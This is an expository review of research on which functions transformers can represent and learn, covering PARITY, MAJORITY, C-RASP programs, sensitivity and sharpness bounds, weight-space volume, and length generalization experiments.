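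Checking whether a list of directed edges contains a particular edge was surprisingly difficult for the models, which failed when the only training signal was the final yes or no. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled each edge as matching or not. With these changes, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, and one architecture trained on at most 32 edges generalized to 256. Because they changed the order and the labels together, the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

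Weights for the original order are fairly easy to construct. There are 256 possible node names, so 16 signs (+1 or −1) can encode an edge. The softmax head that retrieves a value by its key can then look up the queried edge, and a feed-forward layer can check whether the result matches that edge.

The two experiments gave opposite results for balanced brackets with a single bracket type and unlimited depth. Models with rotary encoding solved the task only up to 64 bracket pairs, even when they trained at the test length. In the length-generalization experiment, one seed of one architecture, which had a special start token and no positional encoding, trained on at most 32 pairs and succeeded up to 256. The C-RASP program for this task also compiles into a transformer without positional encodings, but nobody has shown that the trained model counts brackets the same way. When the depth was limited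 to four, the models learned the task at every training length, but none of the architectures generalized to 256 pairs.

Some correct predictions of failure also do little to explain it. All six expressivity theories classify finding a path through a graph as hard, some based on unproved conjectures, and the models did fail at it. But they failed even on graphs with eight nodes, where theorems about growing inputs do not apply.

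### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 to early 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, the models reliably solved only two tasks at size 128, checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether an edge is in a list, both of which amount to looking for a single item.

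The language models failed on MAJORITY and on retrieving a symbol by position, which small transformers learn easily, yet they solved the edge task, which small transformers did not learn from final answers alone. Unlike the small transformers, the language models had no training aimed at these tasks, so their failures are weak evidence about what their architecture can represent. Tokenization and the mix of training data may matter as much.

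With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and the AND of three specified bits. The bracket task required a list of every legal next token after each prefix, and Altabaa and colleagues think this unusual format caused the errors. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of answers, depending on the format, but excluding those answers would not change any grade. The improvement fits the theory that intermediate tokens let a transformer do more than it can in a single pass, but it does not show that GPT-5 follows any of the known constructions.

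### What a failed run can prove

A transformer may fail at a task because no suitable weights exist, because training does not find them, or because training finds weights that work only at the input lengths used in training. Each explanation requires different evidence.

Only a proof can establish that no suitable weights exist. A failed run shows that one training procedure, with one budget, did not find suitable weights. The first experiment used 2,048 steps, a constant learning rate and a single positional encoding. If a run has a 10% chance of success, five runs will all fail 59% of the time. Even 25 failures in 25 runs are compatible with a success rate of about 11%. The bracket task shows how much the search matters, because only one of the 135 runs in the main search (27 architectures with five seeds each) generalized to size 256.

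A failure of training is easiest to recognize when a model cannot fit its own training examples even though a construction of the right size exists. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, accuracy on the training examples stayed near 50% for PARITY on eight-bit strings. But other researchers have trained transformers that fit PARITY. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, did so with strings of up to 20 bits, and Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, found that models did well at the trained lengths with three different ways of handling position. Very short strings may have helped those models begin to learn, but the experiments do not test this separately. The failure at eight bits is therefore specific to the training setup Altabaa and colleagues used.

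The models in these other experiments failed differently. Cho and colleagues' models, when trained without intermediate steps, dropped to 50% accuracy on strings slightly longer than the training strings. Shaw and colleagues found that their models could handle some longer strings, but not strings with more ones than any training string had. The models had apparently learned which counts are even and which are odd, up to the largest count they had seen.

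A successful training run gives firmer evidence than a failed one because it shows that some weights solve the task at the tested sizes, at least to the required accuracy and on inputs like those in the test. The model may still fail on other inputs, since it can do well on one set without having learned the rule.

### Learning shortcuts instead of the rule

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in BERT, an older language model that reads the whole text at once, on simple logic puzzles. The problem appeared even when training and test puzzles had the same range of sizes. A puzzle might state that Alice is kind, that kind people are happy, and that happy people are proud, then ask whether Alice is proud. One can solve it by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions are already known to hold.

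Zhang and colleagues constructed weights that solve puzzles by applying rules. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies the rules once. They implemented the construction in a 12-layer BERT, where it solved every puzzle that needed up to ten steps. They then trained the same architecture on puzzles that needed at most six steps.

They generated the puzzles in two ways. In the "rules first" set, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the "answers first" set, they decided which statements were true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce every possible puzzle, though with different probabilities. On puzzles that needed six steps, the trained models scored:

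| Training puzzles | Tested on "rules first" | Tested on "answers first" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

A model that had learned the rule would have done well in all four cases. A model trained on both kinds together scored 95.6% on the mixture, but only 55.2% on a variant of "answers first" with more alternative proofs.

The models were using statistical shortcuts. One was based on the number of rules, since more statements follow when there are more rules. In the "rules first" set, the answer was yes for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a new set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The model trained on the original "rules first" set scored only 88.3% on six-step puzzles from the new set, so it had been relying on the number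 of rules. Training on the new set raised accuracy on "answers first" puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%.

That still leaves a large gap, so the number of rules cannot have been the only shortcut. Removing several shortcuts at once quickly increases the number of puzzles needed. To balance the answers for a single combination of three such features, Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 55 times as many.

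Later work found other tasks for which transformers can represent solutions that training did not find. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program that solves all of SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and compiled it into a transformer. The program needs up to 512 layers. They also trained ordinary transformers with up to 256 layers in the encoder, which reads the command, and 256 in the decoder, which writes the actions. All did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers did not help. But other experiments have found ways to make training succeed.

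### What makes a construction learnable

Having the model write intermediate steps is one of the most effective changes, especially when the positional encoding marks which tokens belong together. For PARITY, Cho and colleagues had a model write the running parity. They used position coupling, giving the $k$-th input bit and the $k$-th written bit the same position number so that the model could tell which input bit to use next.

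The better models generalized to strings of up to 35 bits with the intermediate steps alone, and adding position coupling made accuracy nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

The same combination worked for sums of many numbers. Cho and colleagues trained models to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each, and median accuracy was at least 90% on problems with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. With the same intermediate steps but without position coupling, models failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, they trained on numbers of up to ten digits, and median accuracy was at least 78% when multiplying a number of up to 20 digits by one of up to 15.

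Cho and colleagues also constructed a transformer with one layer and four heads that solves the addition task with these aids. It needs to attend to only a fixed number of tokens at each step, and they found similar attention patterns in trained models. But the researchers supplied much of the method by choosing the intermediate results and using the position numbers to mark which digits to add. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to carry out such a procedure at new lengths, which is easier than discovering the procedure from questions and answers.

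The choice of positional encoding also matters without intermediate steps, and no single encoding works for every task. In Altabaa and colleagues' length-generalization tests, sinusoidal encodings worked for retrieving a symbol from one of the first 20 positions, relative encodings worked for one induction hop, and only models without positional encodings succeeded on brackets nested to unlimited depth.

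Intermediate steps also extend the regression example. A single linear layer can take only one step of gradient descent, so its best possible prediction has a large error. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) made a better solution possible by letting the model write out its current estimate of $w$ and read it back before improving it again. Starting from random weights, training found the solution that the theory predicts. All weights shrank to zero except for two blocks, which carry out one step of gradient descent each time the model writes an estimate.

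A more direct way to help is to train the model on the steps of a known program. Shaw and colleagues ran three PARITY programs on the training strings and recorded the hidden state before and after each layer. They then trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce these changes and took the attention weights from the compiled program.

Whether models generalized depended on the program they were trained on. One program passes the running parity from each position to the next and finds the previous position by its relative distance. Models trained on its steps generalized to all tested lengths. When the program used absolute position numbers instead, the models failed on longer strings because the new position numbers had not appeared in training. A third program counts the ones and looks up whether the total is even. Models trained on it failed on strings with more ones than those in training.

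Shaw and colleagues could predict these results without training a model, by removing every part of a program that was not needed for the training strings and checking whether the rest still worked on the test strings. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave results like those of the counting program, even when the model had enough layers to pass the parity along one position at a time.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* went further and started from the constructed weights themselves. The training objective rewarded a short description of the weights as well as correct answers. The experiments again used PARITY and tested the models on longer strings than those in training:

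| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | correct answers only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | short description too | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | short description too | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scored far better on the objective than anything standard training from random weights found. The randomly initialized model therefore failed to generalize because the optimizer missed a much better minimum, not because of the choice of objective. Training also fell short in a simpler test, where a two-layer feed-forward network that only had to copy its input did not reach the short description that a hand-made solution achieved.

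## Why training misses functions that can be represented

The compiled weights for PARITY stay correct on strings longer than those in training, but training from random weights does not produce those weights. Much of the theory about this gap starts from how easily changing one input bit changes a function's output.

### Counting the flips that matter

The sensitivity of a function on a bit string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. For three bits, the values are:

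| Function | 000 and 111 | Each of the other six strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MAJORITY | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flipping any bit changes the parity. For MAJORITY on 011, flipping either 1 changes the answer, but flipping the 0 does not. On 000, no single flip produces a majority of ones. For the function that returns the first bit, only flipping that bit changes the output.

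The average sensitivities of the three functions differ more as strings get longer. On 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for PARITY, about 8 for MAJORITY and still 1 for the first bit. PARITY's average sensitivity equals the string's length, while MAJORITY's grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the length.

### Sharp minima

By Hahn's limit, flipping one of $n$ bits moves the output by only about $1/n$ unless something in the network amplifies the difference. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalization when it divides by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove how much amplification a function $f$ requires:

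$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity of } f}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

$B(x)$ is the combined amplification by all normalization steps on input $x$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For PARITY, the right side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so the weights or the amplification must grow too. For MAJORITY and the first bit, the right side does not grow.

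Strong amplification makes a network fragile. The softmax construction for PARITY by Chiang and Cholak stores its answer as a pair of numbers, $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ is about 0.0002 for 100 bits and its sign gives the parity. Normalization then amplifies the pair. If one bias is wrong by 0.01, the pair becomes $s + 0.01$ and $-s$. The first number is then larger than the second whether $s$ is 0.0002 or −0.0002, so the network gives the same answer for odd and even strings. For six bits, $s$ is about 0.056, and the same error does not change the answer.

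Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer for a highly sensitive function has this weakness. They add a random change of length $\rho$ to the weights and measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output. Suppose the outputs are 1 or −1 and the width is more than 12 times the number of layers. If $n$ goes to infinity first and $\rho$ then goes to zero, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by $n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. This bound is close to 1 for PARITY, the squared change from a confident answer of ±1 to an uninformative 0. It is zero for the other two functions.

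A small enough error in the weights may be harmless for inputs of a fixed length, but any fixed error, however small, should make a transformer fail at PARITY on long enough inputs. This would explain why models that fit short strings fail on longer ones.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and the function that returns the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When models learned 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Sharpness stayed low even at a length of about 300 when models wrote out the running parity as intermediate tokens, because each of these tokens depends on only two bits.

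The theorem describes the loss surface around a solution and does not show that training cannot reach it. Hahn and Rofin had 39 runs converge on 25-bit PARITY. The theorem also covers only transformers without a causal mask.

A preference for low sensitivity also affects how models generalize to unseen inputs. Hahn and Rofin randomly labeled the 1,024 ten-bit strings, trained transformers on some of them, and used the trained models to label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the original random ones, especially when the training set was small. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) found that transformers were less sensitive than several other architectures on vision and language tasks.

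This preference can lead to wrong answers. *Trapped by simplicity* studied how transformers learn functions of a few bits from noisy inputs. The best guess from noisy bits can be a less sensitive function than the true one, which transformers typically failed to recover. In a test designed to exploit the preference, they settled on an incorrect solution, and adding a penalty on sensitive solutions let them escape it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the penalty changed what the models learned.

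### Functions with almost no volume

Average sensitivity can hide differences between strings. Kövér and colleagues therefore count the strings with sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. MAJORITY has exponentially many such strings, because most strings are not close to a tie, while PARITY and the function that returns the first bit have none.

Their theorem concerns transformers without a causal mask whose normalization constant $\varepsilon$ is zero. The positional encodings are fixed, and the other weights come at random from a bounded region. Let $D$ be the width and $L$ the number of layers. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large $N$, the transformer has at least

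$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of length $N$ with sensitivity zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Normalization amplifies strongly only if all $D$ coordinates of a vector are nearly equal. A random bias makes this very unlikely, because $D - 1$ independent differences all have to be small at once.
2. Without strong amplification, the effect of any flip shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. It eventually falls below the margin that separates yes from no, so no flip changes the answer on that string.
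3. The probabilities of exceptions, added up over all lengths, have a finite sum. Almost surely, exceptions therefore occur at only finitely many lengths.

If a function has fewer such strings at all large lengths, the set of weights that compute it correctly has measure zero (zero volume). This applies to PARITY, to the parity of any fixed set of bits, and to every function that returns the bit at one fixed position. It does not apply to MAJORITY, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that compute MAJORITY has positive volume.

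The result reflects the architecture, not just the scarcity of sensitive functions. A function that labels every string at random has a string of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, whereas a random transformer almost surely has many such strings once the input is long enough.

### From "measure zero" to "unlearnable"

Kövér and colleagues call functions such as PARITY and the first bit provably unlearnable. That conclusion needs an assumption about training, because training can approach a set of measure zero. For example, when gradient descent fits $y = wx$ to data from the line $y = 2x$, $w$ moves towards 2, even though that single value has measure zero. After finitely many steps $w$ may be 2.001, which is accurate enough for moderate $x$, but the error exceeds any given tolerance when $x$ is large enough.

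Kövér and colleagues fill the gap with a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian learner starts with a distribution over random weights and increases the probability of those that fit the data. It can never give positive probability to a set that had none at the start. Gradient descent works differently, since it moves the weights. But the injectivity proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests a similar conclusion: with smooth activation functions, finitely many gradient steps cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. (That argument does not directly cover the ReLU units and zero $\varepsilon$ in this theorem.)

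Even if the assumption holds, it implies only that a trained model will almost surely fail at some length. The theorem does not give that length, but its bound shows that it can be large. For four layers and a width of 256, the guaranteed number of strings is about $N^{26.9}$. At 206 bits, this still exceeds the number of possible strings, so the guarantee can begin only at greater lengths.

A lookup with bounded attention scores loses its signal on long enough inputs. At 100 bits, however, every model that Kövér and colleagues trained to output the first bit learned it perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed. Average sensitivity can explain this difference, since it is 100 for PARITY and 1 for the first bit, whereas both functions have measure zero in the limit.

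### Guarantees for idealized learners

Other theorems show that certain functions can be learned from a limited number of examples. They assume a learner that is easier to analyse than gradient descent.

In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) require not only that suitable weights exist, but also that there is a training loss for which any network that minimizes it on a random sample is accurate on new inputs from the same source. They prove that transformers can simulate Turing machines in this sense, using a number of examples polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and $\log T$, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20.

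Earlier simulations, such as the one by Pérez and colleagues, rely on numbers as small as $1/T^2$, so a tiny change in the weights can break them. Wei and colleagues write positions in binary, find the latest visit to a tape cell by binary search, and round values to 0 or 1 after each layer. Rounding keeps small errors from accumulating. For example, if every factor in a chain of 100 multiplications by 1 falls to 0.97, the product drops to 0.05. Rounding after each step turns 0.97 back into 1, and each factor can change by up to a third without affecting the result.

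Wei and colleagues' learner has to minimize a loss based on the smallest change in the weights that would flip an answer. Ordinary training does not use this loss, and they leave open whether any practical method can minimize it. Still, weights near those in their construction compute the same function, which is not true of single-pass transformers for PARITY.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* assumes an even simpler learner, called Guess and Check. It draws all weights at random from a list of $Q$ allowed values and repeats this until the network fits every training example. Suppose a small transformer that runs a C-RASP program fits inside a larger one if $M$ of the larger network's weights take particular values. The other weights are free, because zeros cut their connections to the small network. A random draw then contains the program with probability at least $Q^{-M}$, and

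$$\frac{M \ln Q + 3 \ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples are enough for an error rate below $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$. For a fixed program, $M$ grows in proportion to depth times width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

For $M = 1{,}000$ and 8-bit weights, about 56,000 examples give an error below 10% with probability 95%. But the theorem only bounds the number of guesses at about $10^{2{,}408}$, so it shows that the data can be sufficient but does not solve the search. It also covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so it does not guarantee success on longer inputs.

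### Short programs and longer inputs

The RASP-L conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, is that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP with restricted use of positions. RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacked a program.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. For each $n$, their learner picks a transformer that almost minimizes a measure of complexity among those that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. The measure includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and position-based attention between distant tokens. If a C-RASP program computes the function, the chosen transformers are correct on all inputs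 of up to $n$ tokens once $n$ is large enough.

This works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and every wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for C\*-RASP, a variant in which the vocabulary may grow as well as the length.

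Real training is far from this learner, which for $n = 100$ would have to fit more than $10^{15}$ bit strings exactly and then find a nearly optimal solution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that standard training does not include their measure of complexity. They argue that the measure partly captures a tendency that training already has, because the usual random initialization keeps the term for distant attention small in wide networks.

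The theorem also does not give the required training length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* describes a resulting paradox. Let PARITY$_k$ accept strings with an even number of a's and no more than $k$ of them. A C-RASP program exists for every $k$, such as one that compares the count with each even number up to $k$. The theory therefore predicts length generalization, but in practice transformers fail for values such as $k = 50$. No algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general.

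The paper bounds the number of examples needed to learn two restricted kinds of program, those of C-RASP₊ and those without nested counts. If two such programs define different languages, they differ on a string with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then a b". A learner that has seen every string with a short description can therefore rule out all wrong programs up to a given size. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, whereas the best earlier bound was doubly exponential.

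By this bound, PARITY$_k$ may need a number of examples exponential in $k$, since its program is polynomial in $k$. Checking for more than $k$ a's needs only polynomially many, because its program can include $k$ in binary, which takes six digits for $k = 50$. This counting task generalized much better in the paper's experiments. These are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure on PARITY$_k$ but don't prove that it must occur.

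### What gradient descent provably learns

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) analyses gradient descent on the task of deciding whether a string contains a particular symbol, which is not given in advance. The strings can have any length, although long ones are rare. The transformer has one layer, one head and no positional encoding, with one attention score and one output weight for each of the $d$ symbols. In a good solution, the target symbol has a much higher attention score than the others and an output weight of 2. A fixed bias subtracts 1 from the output.

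They prove that three phases of training find such a solution:

1. One step on the output weights, starting from zero. Strings that contain the target are always positive, so its output weight pulls ahead of the others.
2. One step on the attention scores, which now shifts attention to the target.
3. Further steps on the output weights until the error is small.

The first phase is essential because attention can learn which symbol to favour only if the output weights already distinguish between symbols. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, for some target symbols, one attention step followed by output training leaves an error of at least a fixed constant. The same is true of training only one of the two layers. With 50 symbols, the three-phase method reached 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for training attention first and 86% for training only the output weights.

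This learner is much closer to practice, and it needs only on the order of $d \log d$ examples for a fixed error. But the proof assumes training in separate phases, initialization at zero, and a single very large attention step. For $d = 50$ and an error of 0.01, the required step size exceeds 20,000. In most of the experiments with ordinary joint training, attention also started to change after the output weights did. On a task that required two different symbols, joint training reached 99% accuracy, compared with 93% for training in phases.

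The explicit solution does not work at every length, even though the inputs are called "unbounded". For these values, it gives the target about 2 million times the weight of any other symbol. If a string contains more than about 2 million other symbols, a single target no longer changes the answer. Such strings contribute almost nothing to the error because the average length is 49.

### Comparing the predictors

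*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proposes high globality as another obstacle. A task's globality is the smallest number of tokens one must see, besides knowing how often each token occurs, to gain a useful amount of information about the answer. Telling whether a graph is one large cycle or two smaller ones has high globality, because a few edges reveal almost nothing about the answer. Letting a model use intermediate tokens freely does not remove this barrier. Training it on chosen intermediate steps can, but the resulting model may generalize poorly to new kinds of input.

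The four predictors disagree even on the simplest functions:

| | PARITY | MAJORITY | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | $N$: hard | about $\sqrt{N}$: no obstacle | 1: no obstacle |
| C-RASP program for all lengths | none: hard | short: easy | short: easy |
| Globality | low: no obstacle | low: no obstacle | low: no obstacle |
| Volume of weights at large lengths | zero: hard | positive (conjectured) | zero: hard |
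| Small trained transformers | do not generalize to longer strings | succeed | succeed at practical lengths |

Globality does not predict that PARITY is hard, because the number of ones already determines the answer. Volume in the limit gives the wrong prediction for the first bit at practical lengths. Sensitivity and C-RASP give the right prediction in all three cases, but each fails in other cases. C-RASP, for example, wrongly rules out the induction task that small transformers learned.

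Functions with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. The parity of five fixed bits has an average sensitivity of 5 at any length, yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on such functions with 100-bit strings, the results resembled those for full PARITY. A 100-bit string has about 75 million possible sets of five positions, and no smaller group of bits is correlated with the answer, so gradient descent gets little information about which five bits matter. Hahn and Rofin cite other experiments in which transformers did learn parities of a few bits. Of the four predictors, globality comes closest to measuring how hard this search is, because it counts how many tokens one must see together to find a correlation with the answer.

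### Do short programs have more volume?

Two of the predictors, program length and volume, may be connected. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq sketched an argument for this. Suppose a network can simulate a general-purpose computer, with some of its weights holding the program. A program of $K$ bits fixes about $K$ bits of those weights and leaves the rest free. Random weights then contain the program with a probability of roughly $2^{-(K+c)}$, where $c$ is the number of bits needed for the simulator. Each extra bit of program halves this volume, so a Bayesian learner would favour functions with short programs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* makes a similar argument rigorous for C-RASP by counting fixed weights.

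One objection is that the argument gives only a minimum volume. A network may compute a function directly, without a simulator, and such solutions can occupy a much larger volume. Since $c$ may be thousands of bits, program length may not predict which of two functions has more volume.

Another objection is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot simulate a general-purpose computer in a single pass. PARITY has a short program, a two-state automaton, but almost no weight settings compute it on long inputs. Program length is therefore a useful guide only when the program is written in a language the architecture can run, such as C-RASP for a single pass. When the model writes intermediate tokens, it can run the two-state program, and PARITY becomes easy to learn.

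Finally, gradient descent follows a path from its starting point rather than sampling weights in proportion to volume, so it can miss a solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer. For example, in the experiment with compiled weights for PARITY, training from random weights missed a far shorter solution even though the objective rewarded short descriptions.
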